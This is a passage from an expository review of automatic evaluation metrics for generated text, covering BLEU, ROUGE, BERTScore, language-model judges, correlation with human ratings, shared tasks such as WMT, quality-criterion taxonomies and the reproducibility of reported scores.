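# Standardising automatic evaluation metrics for generated text: what shared tasks have tried and found

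## How automatic metrics score text and how metrics are tested

Natural language generation (NLG) is the automatic production of text in a human language. Translation systems start from a sentence in another language, summarisers from one or more documents, dialogue systems from the conversation so far, and data-to-text systems from structured data such as tables or lists of database facts. Question answering, image captioning and story writing are also NLG tasks. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) extracted details of evaluation from 14,171 conference papers published between 2020 and 2025, and kept 3,334 on the most common kinds of open-ended generation. Of these, 26.1% covered dialogue, 25.4% machine translation, 22.0% summarisation and 13.9% question answering.

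Developers of such a system need to know whether the latest version writes better text than the previous one. Most of these tasks allow many good outputs for the same input, so *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) treats human judgement as the gold standard. But human judgement is slow. According to *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004), even a simple manual evaluation at the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a large American evaluation of summarisers, takes more than 3,000 hours of work. Researchers therefore rely on automatic metrics, procedures that score a generated text without a human reading it. About 95% of the papers that Yang and colleagues analysed use at least one. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra, 2020) counted about ten in use between 2002 and 2014 and at least 36 new ones since 2015. None has proved valid for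 every kind of generation, and since 2007 researchers have organised joint exercises to find out which metrics to trust for which texts.

Most metrics belong to one of three families. Some count the words that a generated text shares with a human-written one, some compare the two texts with a neural network that has learned which words are similar, and the newest use a prompt to have a large language model score the text.

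### Counting shared words

The oldest metrics need a reference text, which is a text that a human wrote for the same input. BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues at IBM devised for machine translation in the early 2000s, works with n-grams, that is, runs of *n* consecutive words. For each *n* from 1 to 4 it takes the share of the n-grams in the generated text that also occur in the reference. This share is the precision $p_n$. Each n-gram of the reference can serve for one match only, so a program gains nothing by repeating "the". BLEU then combines the four precisions in a geometric mean and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP:

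$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP}\cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\Big), \qquad \mathrm{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here *c* is the length of the generated text and *r* is the length of the reference; *N* is usually 4 and each weight $w_n$ is 1/*N*. Without the penalty, a system could score highly by writing only two or three words that are likely to appear in the reference. Standard BLEU adds up the matches over a whole test set before dividing, so it scores a system's entire output rather than individual sentences.

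Lin designed ROUGE for summaries and put the reference in the denominator:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{number of reference n-grams that also occur in the summary}}{\text{number of n-grams in the reference}}$$

ROUGE-N measures recall, which is how much of the reference appears in the summary. Recall is closer than precision to informativeness (how much of the content a reader needs is in the text), but only if the reference contains that content and matching words indicate matching content.

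The assumption about words can easily fail. In the table's example, the reference is "The Eagle is a cheap riverside café", and capitals and punctuation are ignored. The table gives BLEU with *N* = 2 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Generated text | Words matched | Word pairs matched | BLEU (*N* = 2) | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-2 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Eagle is an expensive riverside café" (false) | 5 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 0.60 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
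| "Prices are low at The Eagle, beside the river" (true) | 2 of 9 | 1 of 8 | 0.17 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 1/6 = 0.17 |

The false text scores higher in every column. It copies most of the reference's wording but gets the price wrong, so two of its seven words don't match. The true text reports the same facts in other words, and even its second "the" doesn't count as a match, because the reference has only one. With the usual *N* = 4, both texts would score zero, since neither shares a run of four words with the reference and a single zero precision makes the geometric mean zero. For this reason, researchers use smoothed variants of BLEU to score single sentences.

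Sai and colleagues give a similar example from translation. In their reference translation, the grapefruit is "my most loved fruit". A wrong translation that replaces "loved" with "expensive" matches every other word, while a correct paraphrase that uses "favorite" matches far fewer.

Longer n-grams help with word order, but not reliably. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score because each shares only one word pair with the reference, "the gunman". For such cases Lin's package includes ROUGE-L, which uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps. It gives the first sentence 0.75 and the second 0.5. More references reduce the problem of paraphrase because more wordings earn credit, but people have to write them. Despite these problems, 81.5%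 of the machine translation papers in the analysis by Yang and colleagues report BLEU, using implementations that do not always agree.

### Learned similarity, trained metrics and judges

Paraphrase was also the starting point for Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*. With "people like foreign cars" as the reference, BLEU gives "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore replaces the exact match with a graded one. BERT, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words as well as on the token. The cosine of the angle between two vectors then serves as the similarity of the two tokens. Write $a_1, \dots, a_k$ for the vectors of the reference's tokens and $b_1, \dots, b_l$ for those of the generated text.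 For recall, BERTScore pairs every reference token with its most similar token in the generated text and averages the similarities:

$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ \max_{1 \le j \le l}\ \cos(a_i, b_j)$$

Precision starts from the tokens of the generated text instead. Zhang and colleagues recommend using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Raw scores fall in a narrow part of the scale, so they also offer a rescaled version in which pairs of random sentences score about zero.

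Words used in similar ways can differ in meaning. "Cheap" and "expensive" occur in much the same surroundings, and the formula allows a fairly close match between them. Zhang and colleagues tested a related weakness with sentence pairs that differ by a swap of words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a metric scores a true paraphrase above a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. On ordinary pairs of questions, BERTScore reached 0.761 and BLEU 0.707. On the swapped pairs, BERTScore fell to 0.685 and BLEU to 0.527, which is close to guessing.

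Unlike BERTScore, trained metrics use human ratings. A developer adjusts a pre-trained network until its output predicts the scores that people gave to earlier texts. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, did this with a few thousand rated examples. COMET, now common in translation, uses the same approach, and its variant COMET-QE is reference-free, which means that it predicts the rating from the source sentence and the translation alone. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, point out that references are expensive everywhere and hard to write at all for dialogue, which makes reference-free metrics attractive. But trained metrics need many ratings, which translation has because the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collects them. A metric trained on ratings of one kind of text may also do badly on another.

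A language-model judge is a large language model that scores a text, or picks the better of two, using a quality criterion described in a prompt. It needs no reference text and no ratings to learn from. Yang and colleagues found that under 1% of papers used such judges before 2023 and 46% did in 2025. The share of papers with human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025.

### Testing a metric against human readers

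Any of these procedures will produce a number for any text. Meta-evaluation, the evaluation of the metric itself, is supposed to establish whether that number means anything. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics* (Wei, 2019) describes how to do this, largely following WMT's approach.

The experimenter begins with the outputs of several systems for the same inputs. The systems should be of different types, because a metric may work better on some types than on others. For instance, BLEU scores correlate poorly with human judgments of rule-based translation systems, and the correlations rise when a study leaves those systems out.

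In the method WMT adopted in 2017 for collecting human ratings, each rater scores a translation by moving a slider between 0 and 100. The organisers convert each score to its deviation from that rater's average, which makes strict and lenient raters comparable, and then take the mean over many raters. To find out how many raters are enough, they first collect about a hundred ratings for each of a few translations and see how many it takes for the mean to settle.

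The metric then scores the same texts, and a correlation coefficient expresses how well the two sets of scores agree.

How well a metric correlates with human ratings depends heavily on what the raters had to judge. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites two older studies with opposite results. Stent and colleagues concluded in 2005 that metrics were better suited to measuring adequacy (the preservation of content) than fluency, while Reiter and Belz found in 2009 that most metrics correlated more strongly with fluency than with accuracy. Both findings can be true, because a correlation is specific to a task, a criterion and a set of systems. However, papers often don't state the criterion. Yang and colleagues read a sample of 50 papers by hand and found that only 21–36% of the mentions of a metric stated what it was meant to measure.

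Three coefficients are in common use. All run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no association. Pearson's *r* measures how close the points lie to a straight line when one plots metric scores against human scores. It takes the size of differences into account, and DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, note the drawback, which is sensitivity to outliers. One dreadful system that any metric would put last can raise *r* even if the metric cannot separate the others. Spearman's ρ replaces the scores by ranks before doing the same calculation. Kendall's τ goes through all pairs and takes the number that both sides order alike, minus the number that they order differently, divided by the total. Suppose five systems have these average scores:

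| System | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.31 |
| B | 74 | 0.34 |
| C | 65 | 0.27 |
| D | 58 | 0.19 |
| E | 40 | 0.22 |

Five systems make ten pairs. The metric reverses A and B, and also D and E, and it orders the other eight pairs as the raters did. So τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The same data give a ρ of 0.8 and an *r* just below that, which is worth remembering when one paper reports τ and another reports *r*: the lower number need not belong to the worse metric. (Ties complicate τ, and several variants exist to handle them.)

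Five systems are also very few. A metric that ordered them at random would reach a τ of 0.6 or more about 12% of the time (14 of the 120 possible orders). Wei gives five as the minimum number of systems for a correlation to be statistically significant. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) reports a perfect τ for most of the metrics it tests on Indian languages, including BLEU and BERTScore, and takes this as confirmation that they rank systems effectively. But the only other values it gives for either task are 0.33 and −0.33, which would fit a ranking of just three systems, where τ can only be ±0.33 or ±1. If there were only three, the perfect scores are weak evidence, because a random order would be perfect one time in six.

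Showing that one metric beats another requires a further test of whether the difference between their correlations could be due to chance. When WMT applied such a test to Chinese–English translation in 2017, nine metrics were joint winners. Many researchers do not compare their metric with human ratings at all. In Yang and colleagues' collection, 254 of the 679 papers that used language-model judges explicitly checked the judge against human ratings.

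### Ranking systems and scoring single texts

The table of five systems has one average per system, so the τ of 0.6 describes agreement at system level. Segment level concerns single texts; in translation a segment is usually a sentence. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives the usual formulas for *m* systems and *n* inputs, with *X* for the human scores, *Y* for the metric's and *C* for whichever coefficient one has chosen:

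$$r_{\text{system}} = C(\bar{X}, \bar{Y}), \qquad r_{\text{segment}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(X_i, Y_i)$$

At system level, researchers average each system's metric scores and human scores over all inputs, then correlate the *m* pairs of averages. At segment level, they correlate the *m* pairs of scores for each input separately, then average the *n* results. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) lists other methods, such as pooling all texts into one correlation or grouping them by system, so the term "segment-level correlation" alone doesn't identify the exact calculation.

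A metric can correlate strongly with human ratings at the system level but weakly at the segment level. On Chinese–English translations from WMT's 2018 data, Zhang and colleagues measured a system-level Pearson correlation of 0.978 for BLEU and 0.988 for BERTScore, over 14 systems. At the segment level, Kendall's τ was 0.178 for BLEU and 0.264 for BERTScore. Part of the drop comes from the change of coefficient. Still, these τ values mean that, ties aside, BLEU put about 59 of every 100 pairs of translations in the same order as the raters, and BERTScore about 63, compared with 50 expected from random ordering. The low segment-level correlations are not limited to Chinese. For 2019 data, *DiffScore* (2026) reports average segment-level τ values over seven languages into English of 0.219 for BLEU, 0.202 for ROUGE-1 and 0.343 for BERTScore.

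Averaging explains most of the difference. Suppose that each of system B's translations is 2 points better than system A's on a 100-point scale, and that the metric makes a random error on each text with a standard deviation of 10 points. On a single sentence, the metric scores B higher only about 56 times in 100. Over 1,000 sentences, the errors largely cancel. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 0.45 points, so the metric scores B higher practically every time.

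This works only if the errors are unrelated to which system wrote the text. If one system paraphrases more than another, a word-overlap metric will consistently score it too low, and a bigger test set won't correct that. BLEU's trouble with rule-based translation is probably this kind of error.

Wei found another reason in the 2017 Chinese–English data, after sorting the translations into a bad, an average and a good third by human rating. The BLEU scores of the bad and average thirds overlapped heavily, but translations with very high scores were nearly always good, because they were near copies of the reference. A strong system produces more near copies, and these alone raise its average, even if its other translations score poorly. One exception was an output of two words and a full stop that left a person's name in Chinese characters. It scored 0.707, though raters placed it in the bad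 third. Another was a readable sentence about the closure of two factories, which scored 0.066 despite being in the good third.

A metric that works only on averages is good enough for a developer choosing between two systems, but not for someone trying to find the sentence with the wrong price in it. Larger models have not removed this gap so far. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) reports strong results for large language models at system level, but baseline metrics with a reference outperformed them at segment level.

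Even a very high system-level correlation may hold for only one task. Zhang and colleagues also tested metrics on twelve image-captioning systems. People had judged what share of each system's captions were at least as good as human ones. BLEU's correlation with that share was −0.019. BERTScore's recall had a correlation of 0.888, but its precision had −0.105 and its F1, the version they recommend for translation, had 0.322.

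### What a shared task fixes

Tests like these need many systems, common inputs and one consistent set of human ratings, which a single research group usually can't produce. A shared task provides them. The organisers give every team the same data, collect the outputs in a set format by a set date, and score them all the same way, so differences in the results come from the submissions and not from the choice of test set or scoring script.

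In most shared tasks, teams submit text generators or their output, and the organisers evaluate the texts. In the general translation task of WMT (2026), for example, human raters evaluate the entries. In a metrics task, teams submit evaluators. The organisers hand out texts that other people's systems have produced, each team returns its scores, and the organisers compare these with human ratings that the teams have not seen. For the evaluation task at WMT's *Eleventh Conference on Machine Translation* (2026), the organisers released a common test set and submission formats in July and accepted entries until 2 August. The task focuses on systems that can judge a translation in context (WMT, 2026).

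Researchers often test metrics on the ratings from shared tasks for generators. WMT's metrics task has long used the outputs and ratings of its translation task, and Lin tested ROUGE on summaries that people had judged for DUC between 2001 and 2003. Tasks for generators also use metrics to rank systems, with some risk. In 2025 the organisers of WMT's translation task sent participants a provisional ranking based on automatic metrics. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that this ranking may favour systems with re-ranking, which produce several candidate translations and use an automatic score to pick one. Such a system has already selected its output by much the same measure that the ranking uses. The organisers announced that human evaluation would replace the provisional ranking.

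## Why informativeness and contextual quality vary by task

A shared task makes results comparable within one kind of text generation. A metric that does well there may still be useless for another kind, because the same word for quality can refer to different measurements. For example, the informativeness of "The museum reopened on Monday after two years of repairs" depends on what the sentence is for.

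How informative a sentence is depends on the task. One example is "The museum reopened on Monday after two years of repairs." If it summarises a news article whose three main points are that the museum has reopened, entry is now free and the repairs cost twice the budget, it gives only one of them. If a program wrote it from a database record of the reopening, the day, the length of the closure, the reason for it and the number of visitors expected, it gives four of the five facts. As a translation of "Le musée a rouvert lundi après deux ans de travaux", it leaves nothing out. As a reply to "Is it open on Sundays?", it doesn't answer the visitor's question, whereas "Yes, from ten" would.

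One formula covers all four cases. Let *N* be the set of facts that the reader needs and *T* the set of facts that the text conveys. Then

$$\text{informativeness} = \frac{|N \cap T|}{|N|}$$

| Use of the sentence | What belongs in *N* | Share conveyed | Effect of an extra true detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summary | The article's main points | 1/3 | Takes space from the main points |
| Text from a database | The facts in the record | 4/5 | An error if the record lacks it |
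| Translation | Everything in the source sentence | 4/4 | An error |
| Reply to a question | The answer | 0/1 | Often harmless, sometimes welcome |

The division is trivial, but determining *N* is difficult. For the translator, *N* is the source sentence, and for the database program it is the record, so the input determines what the text should contain. The summariser's input is a whole article, and somebody has to decide which parts matter. In the dialogue, the question determines what kind of fact the reader needs, but the fact itself (the opening hours) has to come from somewhere else.

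Sai and colleagues make the same case with examples from seven tasks. In one, an article reports that a council is setting up an academy to train mental health staff. A summary that mentions only the council's hope of shorter waiting times is accurate but omits the main news, the academy. In another, someone asks how jellyfish function without brains. The answer that they are invertebrates with short lives is true but doesn't address the question. A caption, however, can leave out the sky without being worse. Dialogue is the hardest case because good replies don't have to agree with each other. If one speaker doubts that the other can do 30 push-ups a minute, the other can reasonably offer to prove it or admit to joking.

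Sai and colleagues conclude that the criteria vary too widely for any single metric to serve several tasks. NLG researchers had already raised this objection in 2006 and 2007, when they were debating whether to hold shared tasks at all. The examples show that the tasks need different comparisons, but not whether one metric could make several of them. Answering that requires first knowing how many different comparisons there are.

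### A taxonomy of quality criteria

Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design*, present the Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy (QCET). They took 933 evaluation experiments from three surveys and grouped those that assessed the same thing, even if they named it differently. This produced 114 quality criteria, which are the properties that scores are meant to capture. The taxonomy covers both automatic metrics and human evaluation.

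To find the criterion behind an experiment, they ask what the experimenters would count as a better system. In one of their examples, eight people booked flights through a dialogue system. In another, 200 people searched with two rival search algorithms. Both teams timed the users and would count a system as better if people finished sooner, so both experiments belong under Task Completion Speed despite their different designs. Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020) had earlier proposed separating what an evaluation assesses from how it does so.

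The first division in QCET concerns what an evaluator has to look at besides the generated text:

| The evaluator compares the text with | Example of a criterion | The same kind of question about the museum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | Fluency | Does it read well? |
| The input | Absence of Omissions | Does it include every fact in the record? |
| Target texts | Similarity to Target Outputs | How many words does it share with a journalist's version? |
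| An external standard | Task Completion Speed | Does the visitor find out sooner whether to come on Sunday? |

BLEU and the other word-overlap metrics belong in the third row, which helps explain how they spread to every task. Whoever writes the reference text decides what belongs in *N*, and the metric scores outputs against that choice. The same word-recall formula therefore approximates completeness when the reference is a translation, and the choice of main points when it is a summary. In dialogue, a single reference is only one of many good replies, so the score is a poor measure of quality.

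Each branch then divides into three types of quality: correctness, goodness and features. Correctness criteria are based on countable errors, so a perfect text has none. For goodness criteria, such as fluency, nobody can state in general what a perfect text would be. Features are properties such as complexity, where the better end of the scale depends on the purpose. A text simplifier should produce simple sentences, but a story generator perhaps should not. A last division separates form, content and the text as a whole. Checking the museum sentence against a database record tests correctness, because one can count the missing facts. Checking it as a summary tests goodness, unless somebody first lists the main points.

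Belz and colleagues list informativeness among the criteria for which the evaluator needs only the text, but it only partly fits there. In the notes to the longer version, *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (2025), Belz, Mille and Thomson explain that informativeness can mean information density, information sufficiency or both. Density fits, since the museum sentence contains four facts in ten words whatever it is used for. But a text is sufficient if it has the right level of information "for a given scenario", and the scenario is not in the text. Their example from the literature also depends on a scenario. In 2006, Green asked students to edit generated texts on genetic counselling until the level of information was right, and measured how much they edited. The students could hardly have done this without some idea of the lay readers for whom the texts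 were intended.

Contextual quality (how well a text fits its input, the preceding conversation, its reader and its purpose) mostly needs an external standard. Belz and colleagues point out that a native speaker could well say "Is your bank account overdrawn", but not in the middle of cooking instructions or to a six-year-old. A rater who sees only the question can't tell whether it fits its context. QCET has three criteria for naturalness in context, one for form, one for content and one for the text as a whole, but a paper that reports "naturalness" may have measured none of them. In 2018, Novikova and colleagues collected "naturalness" ratings for text generated from data by asking raters "Could the utterance have been produced by a native speaker?" That question doesn't refer to any context, so Belz and colleagues classify the criterion as Native Speaker Likeness.

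Their longest worked example is a program that picks out highlights from hotel descriptions for a booking site. The company wants highlights that "cover the main selling points", which combines three requirements. The highlights have to include the most important attractions, leave out facts in the description that would put guests off (such as a long distance from the centre), and express the rest clearly. Absence of Omissions, which would suit a translation, is the wrong criterion here because the program is supposed to omit most of its input. Kamath and colleagues, who built such a system, asked raters about informativeness and clarity but did not separately check for unattractive facts.

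### Twenty years of criterion names

*Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) was the first of the three surveys behind QCET. It covered all 578 papers from the two main NLG meetings between 2000 and 2019, the International Natural Language Generation Conference and its European counterpart. Of these, 165 reported a human evaluation, and together they contained 478 evaluations of a single criterion each. The papers used 204 different names for what they assessed. Howcroft and colleagues grouped these by what the raters had apparently judged and found 71 distinct criteria.

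So about two thirds of the names were superfluous. The opposite problem, one name with several meanings, is worse for anyone who wants to validate a metric:

| Name in the papers | Number of different meanings |
|---|---|
| Fluency | 15 |
| Readability | 10 |
| Coherence | 8 |
| Naturalness | 6 |
| Informativeness | 4 |

Some of the meanings combine criteria, as when raters are asked how grammatical and readable a text is. Informativeness has only four meanings, compared with fifteen for fluency, but they differ widely. In some papers the raters judged whether the content was correct given the input, and in others how good it was given the input, for instance whether it included the important parts. Elsewhere they judged how much information the text contained, or whether it was an informative kind of text. A metric developer who pooled ratings of "informativeness" from these papers would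 be training or testing the metric on a mixture of different criteria.

Often a reader can't find out which meaning applies. Of the 478 evaluations, 279 had no definition of the criterion, 311 did not include the question that raters answered, and 98 had no name for the criterion. Howcroft and colleagues had to infer the criterion from the rest of the paper, which took 25 to 30 minutes per paper, and they did not agree well even though they were specialists in the field. On a test set of ten papers, nine annotators working alone reached an agreement of 0.12 on the criterion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The five who agreed best with everyone else reached 0.25. Howcroft and colleagues revised their guidelines once more before the final round, but the figure of 71 is still best read as an estimate.

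### Which metrics researchers use for which tasks

Howcroft and colleagues covered human evaluation at specialist meetings. Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence on automatic metrics and on the years since. The 14,171 papers in their study come from the main conferences of ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, which cover language processing in general, and the specialist INLG.

There were too many papers to read by hand, so Yang and colleagues gave the full text of each one to three open language models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B). Each model answered four yes-or-no questions about whether the paper dealt with NLG and whether it used automatic metrics, language-model judges and human evaluation. For each yes, the models also listed details such as the metrics and criteria. A majority vote decided the yes-or-no answers and left 8,665 NLG papers, which a fourth model then checked against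 the text. Yang and colleagues then removed 15 tasks that involve no free text or have answers that a program can verify, such as code generation and mathematics. They kept the 30 most common remaining tasks, which left 3,334 papers to analyse.

Eleven researchers tested the extraction on 110 papers that the models had classed as NLG. Two of them read each paper, and a third settled disagreements. The models' final answers matched the researchers' for 95% of papers on the use of judges and 90% on human evaluation, but only 77% on whether the paper was about NLG and 75% on metrics. Nearly all the errors were papers wrongly included, and many of these were dropped when tasks were later removed. In a separate sample of 120 rejected papers, both readers agreed with 117 of the rejections. The broad counts therefore look sound.

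To find out which metrics belong to which tasks, Yang and colleagues compare how common a metric is inside and outside a task:

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{P(\text{metric} \mid \text{task})}{P(\text{metric} \mid \text{other tasks})}$$

Exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer, appears in 136 of the 462 papers on question answering (29.4%) and in 90 of the other 2,872 (3.1%), a ratio of 9.4. A ratio near 1 means that researchers use the metric about as often for that task as for others. The ratio needs a significance test because a handful of papers can produce a large value. One pairing of metric and task has a ratio of 9.2 based on only three papers, and it fails the test.

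| Task | Metric in frequent use | Metric most specific to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | BLEU | COMET, 19 times as common as elsewhere |
| Summarisation | ROUGE, BERTScore | FactCC, which checks a summary's facts |
| Dialogue | BLEU | Distinct, which measures the variety of the wording |
| Question answering | Exact match | Exact match |

BLEU was made for translation, but its ratio there is only 2.6 because so many researchers working on other tasks use it too. The share of translation papers using BLEU fell from 88.6% in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025, when COMET reached 39.0%. In dialogue, BLEU is the most frequent metric, but its ratio is about 1, so it has no particular connection to the task.

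Yang and colleagues looked for pairs of metrics and criteria that occur in the same papers. In both dialogue and summarisation, the popular metrics BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and METEOR (another metric that compares a text with a reference) occur with the popular criteria of coherence, fluency and relevance to the input. They found no significant pairs among the task-specific metrics and criteria. FactCC came closest to a deliberate choice, as it occurs almost only with factual truth, which its developers designed it to measure.

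Two items can occur in the same paper without the authors linking them, so the direct evidence comes from the sample of 50 papers read by hand. Authors stated a criterion for BLEU in 12% of its mentions and for ROUGE in 11%, but never for BERTScore or METEOR. They disagreed about what each metric measured. They used BLEU for coherence, content retention or relevance, and ROUGE for relevance, text reuse, or grammar and redundancy. Only 6% of the papers gave a criterion for every metric they used. The sample is small, and its two annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement).

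Yang and colleagues' data on the criteria are weaker than their data on the metrics. They found 7,418 different names for criteria, added six criteria that QCET lacked, including engagingness, empathy and the absence of toxic content, and had a language model assign the names to QCET. Two annotators approved of most assignments in a sample of 155, giving average marks of 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5. However, the model saw only the name of each criterion, not its definition or the question put to raters. Howcroft and colleagues had found that names are a poor guide to what people measured, so the counts show only which terms researchers use. The counts suggest that the use of informativeness in human evaluations of dialogue and summaries has declined sharply. Researchers on summarisation now more often ask raters about omissions and factual truth, which are narrower criteria and leave less room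 for different readings.

### Checking language-model judges

A developer can write any criterion into a judge's prompt, so a judge looks like a way around the problem of one metric per task. Whether it then measures that criterion is an empirical matter, and Yang and colleagues counted how often anyone had looked. Their percentages differ widely because the denominators do:

| Papers that check a judge against human ratings | As a share of | Result |
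|---|---|---|
| 254 | 433 papers that use both a judge and human evaluation | 58.7% |
| 254 | 679 papers that use a judge | 37.4% |
| 254 | all 3,334 papers, 2020–2025 | under 8% |
| Those from 2025 only | all papers from 2025 | 16% |

The figure of under 8% in the paper's abstract makes the neglect look worse than it is, because most of the 3,334 papers used no judge and had nothing to check. The 16% figure has the same problem to a lesser degree, since only 46% of the papers from 2025 used a judge, and about a third of those checked it. The most useful figure is 37.4%, which means that more than six in ten papers with a judge give no evidence that it agrees with people on the texts in question. Of these papers, 246 had no human ratings to compare. The other 179 did, and in about three quarters of those, the people and the judge had rated at least one criterion in common, so the papers could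 have reported a comparison but didn't.

Yang and colleagues took the results of the checks from 70 papers that people had read, because the conversion from PDF had lost most tables and with them most correlations for single criteria. Judges had fairly high median correlations with human ratings of overall quality. For fluency and coherence, the medians were near 0.4 or below, and the correlations varied widely between papers. Agreement was also poor on usefulness for a task, which is the part of contextual quality that matters most to a reader. Some of the variation may come from the human ratings, since "fluency" is unlikely to mean the same thing in all 70 papers.

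### Relations that recur across tasks

Defenders of a common metric can reasonably reply that some comparisons come up in nearly every task. If the museum reopened on Monday, a text that puts the reopening on Tuesday is wrong whether it is a summary, a rendering of the record, a translation or a reply. Sai and colleagues argue against a single metric, but they still require summaries to be consistent with the source, answers with the background documents and captions with the image. In Yang and colleagues' counts, Consistency with Input is among the ten most frequent criteria for both human raters and judges. Relevance to Input ranks second for human raters, with 805 papers to fluency's 806, and third for judges. Developers have since built metrics on such recurring comparisons.

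The reply supports a common metric only if the relation is the same in each task, and the counts can't establish that. The category Relevance to Input includes papers that used the term "relevance" and papers that used "adequacy". An adequate translation keeps the whole meaning of the source, but a reply can be relevant to a question without preserving any of its content. Under Consistency with Input, the human evaluations include "meaning preservation" and "faithfulness", and the evaluations by judges include "instruction-following", even though a summary can be faithful to an article and still ignore an instruction to stay under fifty words.

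A metric shared across tasks would also have to handle additions that are true but not supported by the input. Suppose the generated text reads "The museum in Leeds reopened on Monday", and the input doesn't mention Leeds, though the museum is in fact there. In translation this addition is a mistake, but a dialogue system that looked up the location may have helped the visitor. The metric would have to either treat such additions the same way in both tasks or have a setting that the user changes from task to task, and the setting would bring back some of the task-dependence.

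The metric's scores would then have to correlate with human ratings of that one criterion within each task. A single correlation over texts from all tasks could mislead. If raters and metric both give translations high scores and dialogue replies low ones, the pooled correlation will be high even if the metric orders the translations at random. The raters would also need to have answered the same question in every task, and Howcroft and colleagues' evidence suggests they seldom have.

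A metric could pass all these consistency tests and still not measure informativeness, because a text can be consistent with its source and leave out what it has to state. "The museum reopened", for example, is consistent with the article, the record and the French sentence. To score it for informativeness, the metric would need *N* as a further input: the list of main points for the summary, the record for the database text, the answer for the visitor. For a translation or a database text, *N* comes with the task. For a summary, someone has to write it, and two people who read the same article may write different lists.

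## Why the same evaluation can give different numbers

Two research groups can use the same criterion, metric and test data and still report different scores for the same system. Metric software has settings that papers often don't report, and a second panel of human raters may disagree with the first. Researchers can't tell whether a higher score means better text unless the scores are repeatable.

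### The settings behind a BLEU score

BLEU counts matching runs of words, so it depends on what counts as a word. Tokenisation is the step that splits a text into words and punctuation marks. If the software keeps "rich-text" as one token, a translation with "rich text" gets no credit for it; if the software splits at the hyphen, both words match. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, measured how much such choices matter. He took the output of one system, online-B, from WMT's 2017 translation task and scored it after processing the output and the reference in different ways:

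| Processing | German to English | English to Russian | English to Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moses, a common tokeniser | 31.2 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| Moses, with compounds split | 31.7 | 33.3 | 22.6 |
| Moses, with rare words replaced by one symbol | 31.4 | 33.8 | 25.4 |
| WMT's own tokenisation | 33.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| WMT's own, all in lower case | 34.2 | 32.8 | 22.4 |

The translations are the same in every row. WMT's tokenisation gives a score 1.8 points higher than Moses for German to English but 1.3 points lower for English to Russian, so no fixed correction converts one BLEU score into the other. Lower-casing adds about another point in the German column, because "The" then matches "the". The row with rare words shows the effect of a mistake that a researcher could easily make. Many older systems replaced rare words with a placeholder, and if the same script also processes the reference,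 any two rare words match. Post once found that his own scripts had been altering the reference, which moved his scores by half a point.

The number of references has a larger effect. Online-B's Finnish output scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. Smoothing hardly affects scores for a whole test set, which nearly always contains some matching runs of four words. Scores can also come from different versions of the same test set. WMT's 2014 English–German set has versions with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and many researchers don't specify which they used.

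Post points out that many papers report gains smaller than these differences. He tried to find out which configuration seven well-known papers had used, but couldn't determine it for four of them. One of the four is the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models.

His remedy was a program, SacreBLEU. The user gives it untokenised output, and the program downloads the reference itself, applies WMT's tokenisation to both texts and prints a signature that records the settings. *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?* (2026), for example, gives the signature "nrefs:1 case:mixed eff:no tok:13a smooth:exp version:2.5.1". This records one reference, capitals kept, WMT's tokenisation (13a), exponential smoothing and the program's version. "eff:no" means that a setting for texts too short to contain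 long n-grams was off.

SacreBLEU helps only if all the scores in a comparison come from it. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), an audit of 769 papers, found that nearly 40% of those from 2019 and 2020 compared their results with scores copied from other papers. Authors who copied BLEU scores did not always use SacreBLEU, and those who used it often left out the signature. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024) found references to SacreBLEU in 183 of 345 translation papers, just over half.

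### ROUGE software and missing details

ROUGE has the same problem, but no remedy is as widely accepted. *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for generating citation texts, reports that switching ROUGE packages while re-implementing earlier systems raised scores by about 3 points. Only the second package applied stemming by default, which reduces "repairs" and "repaired" to the same form.

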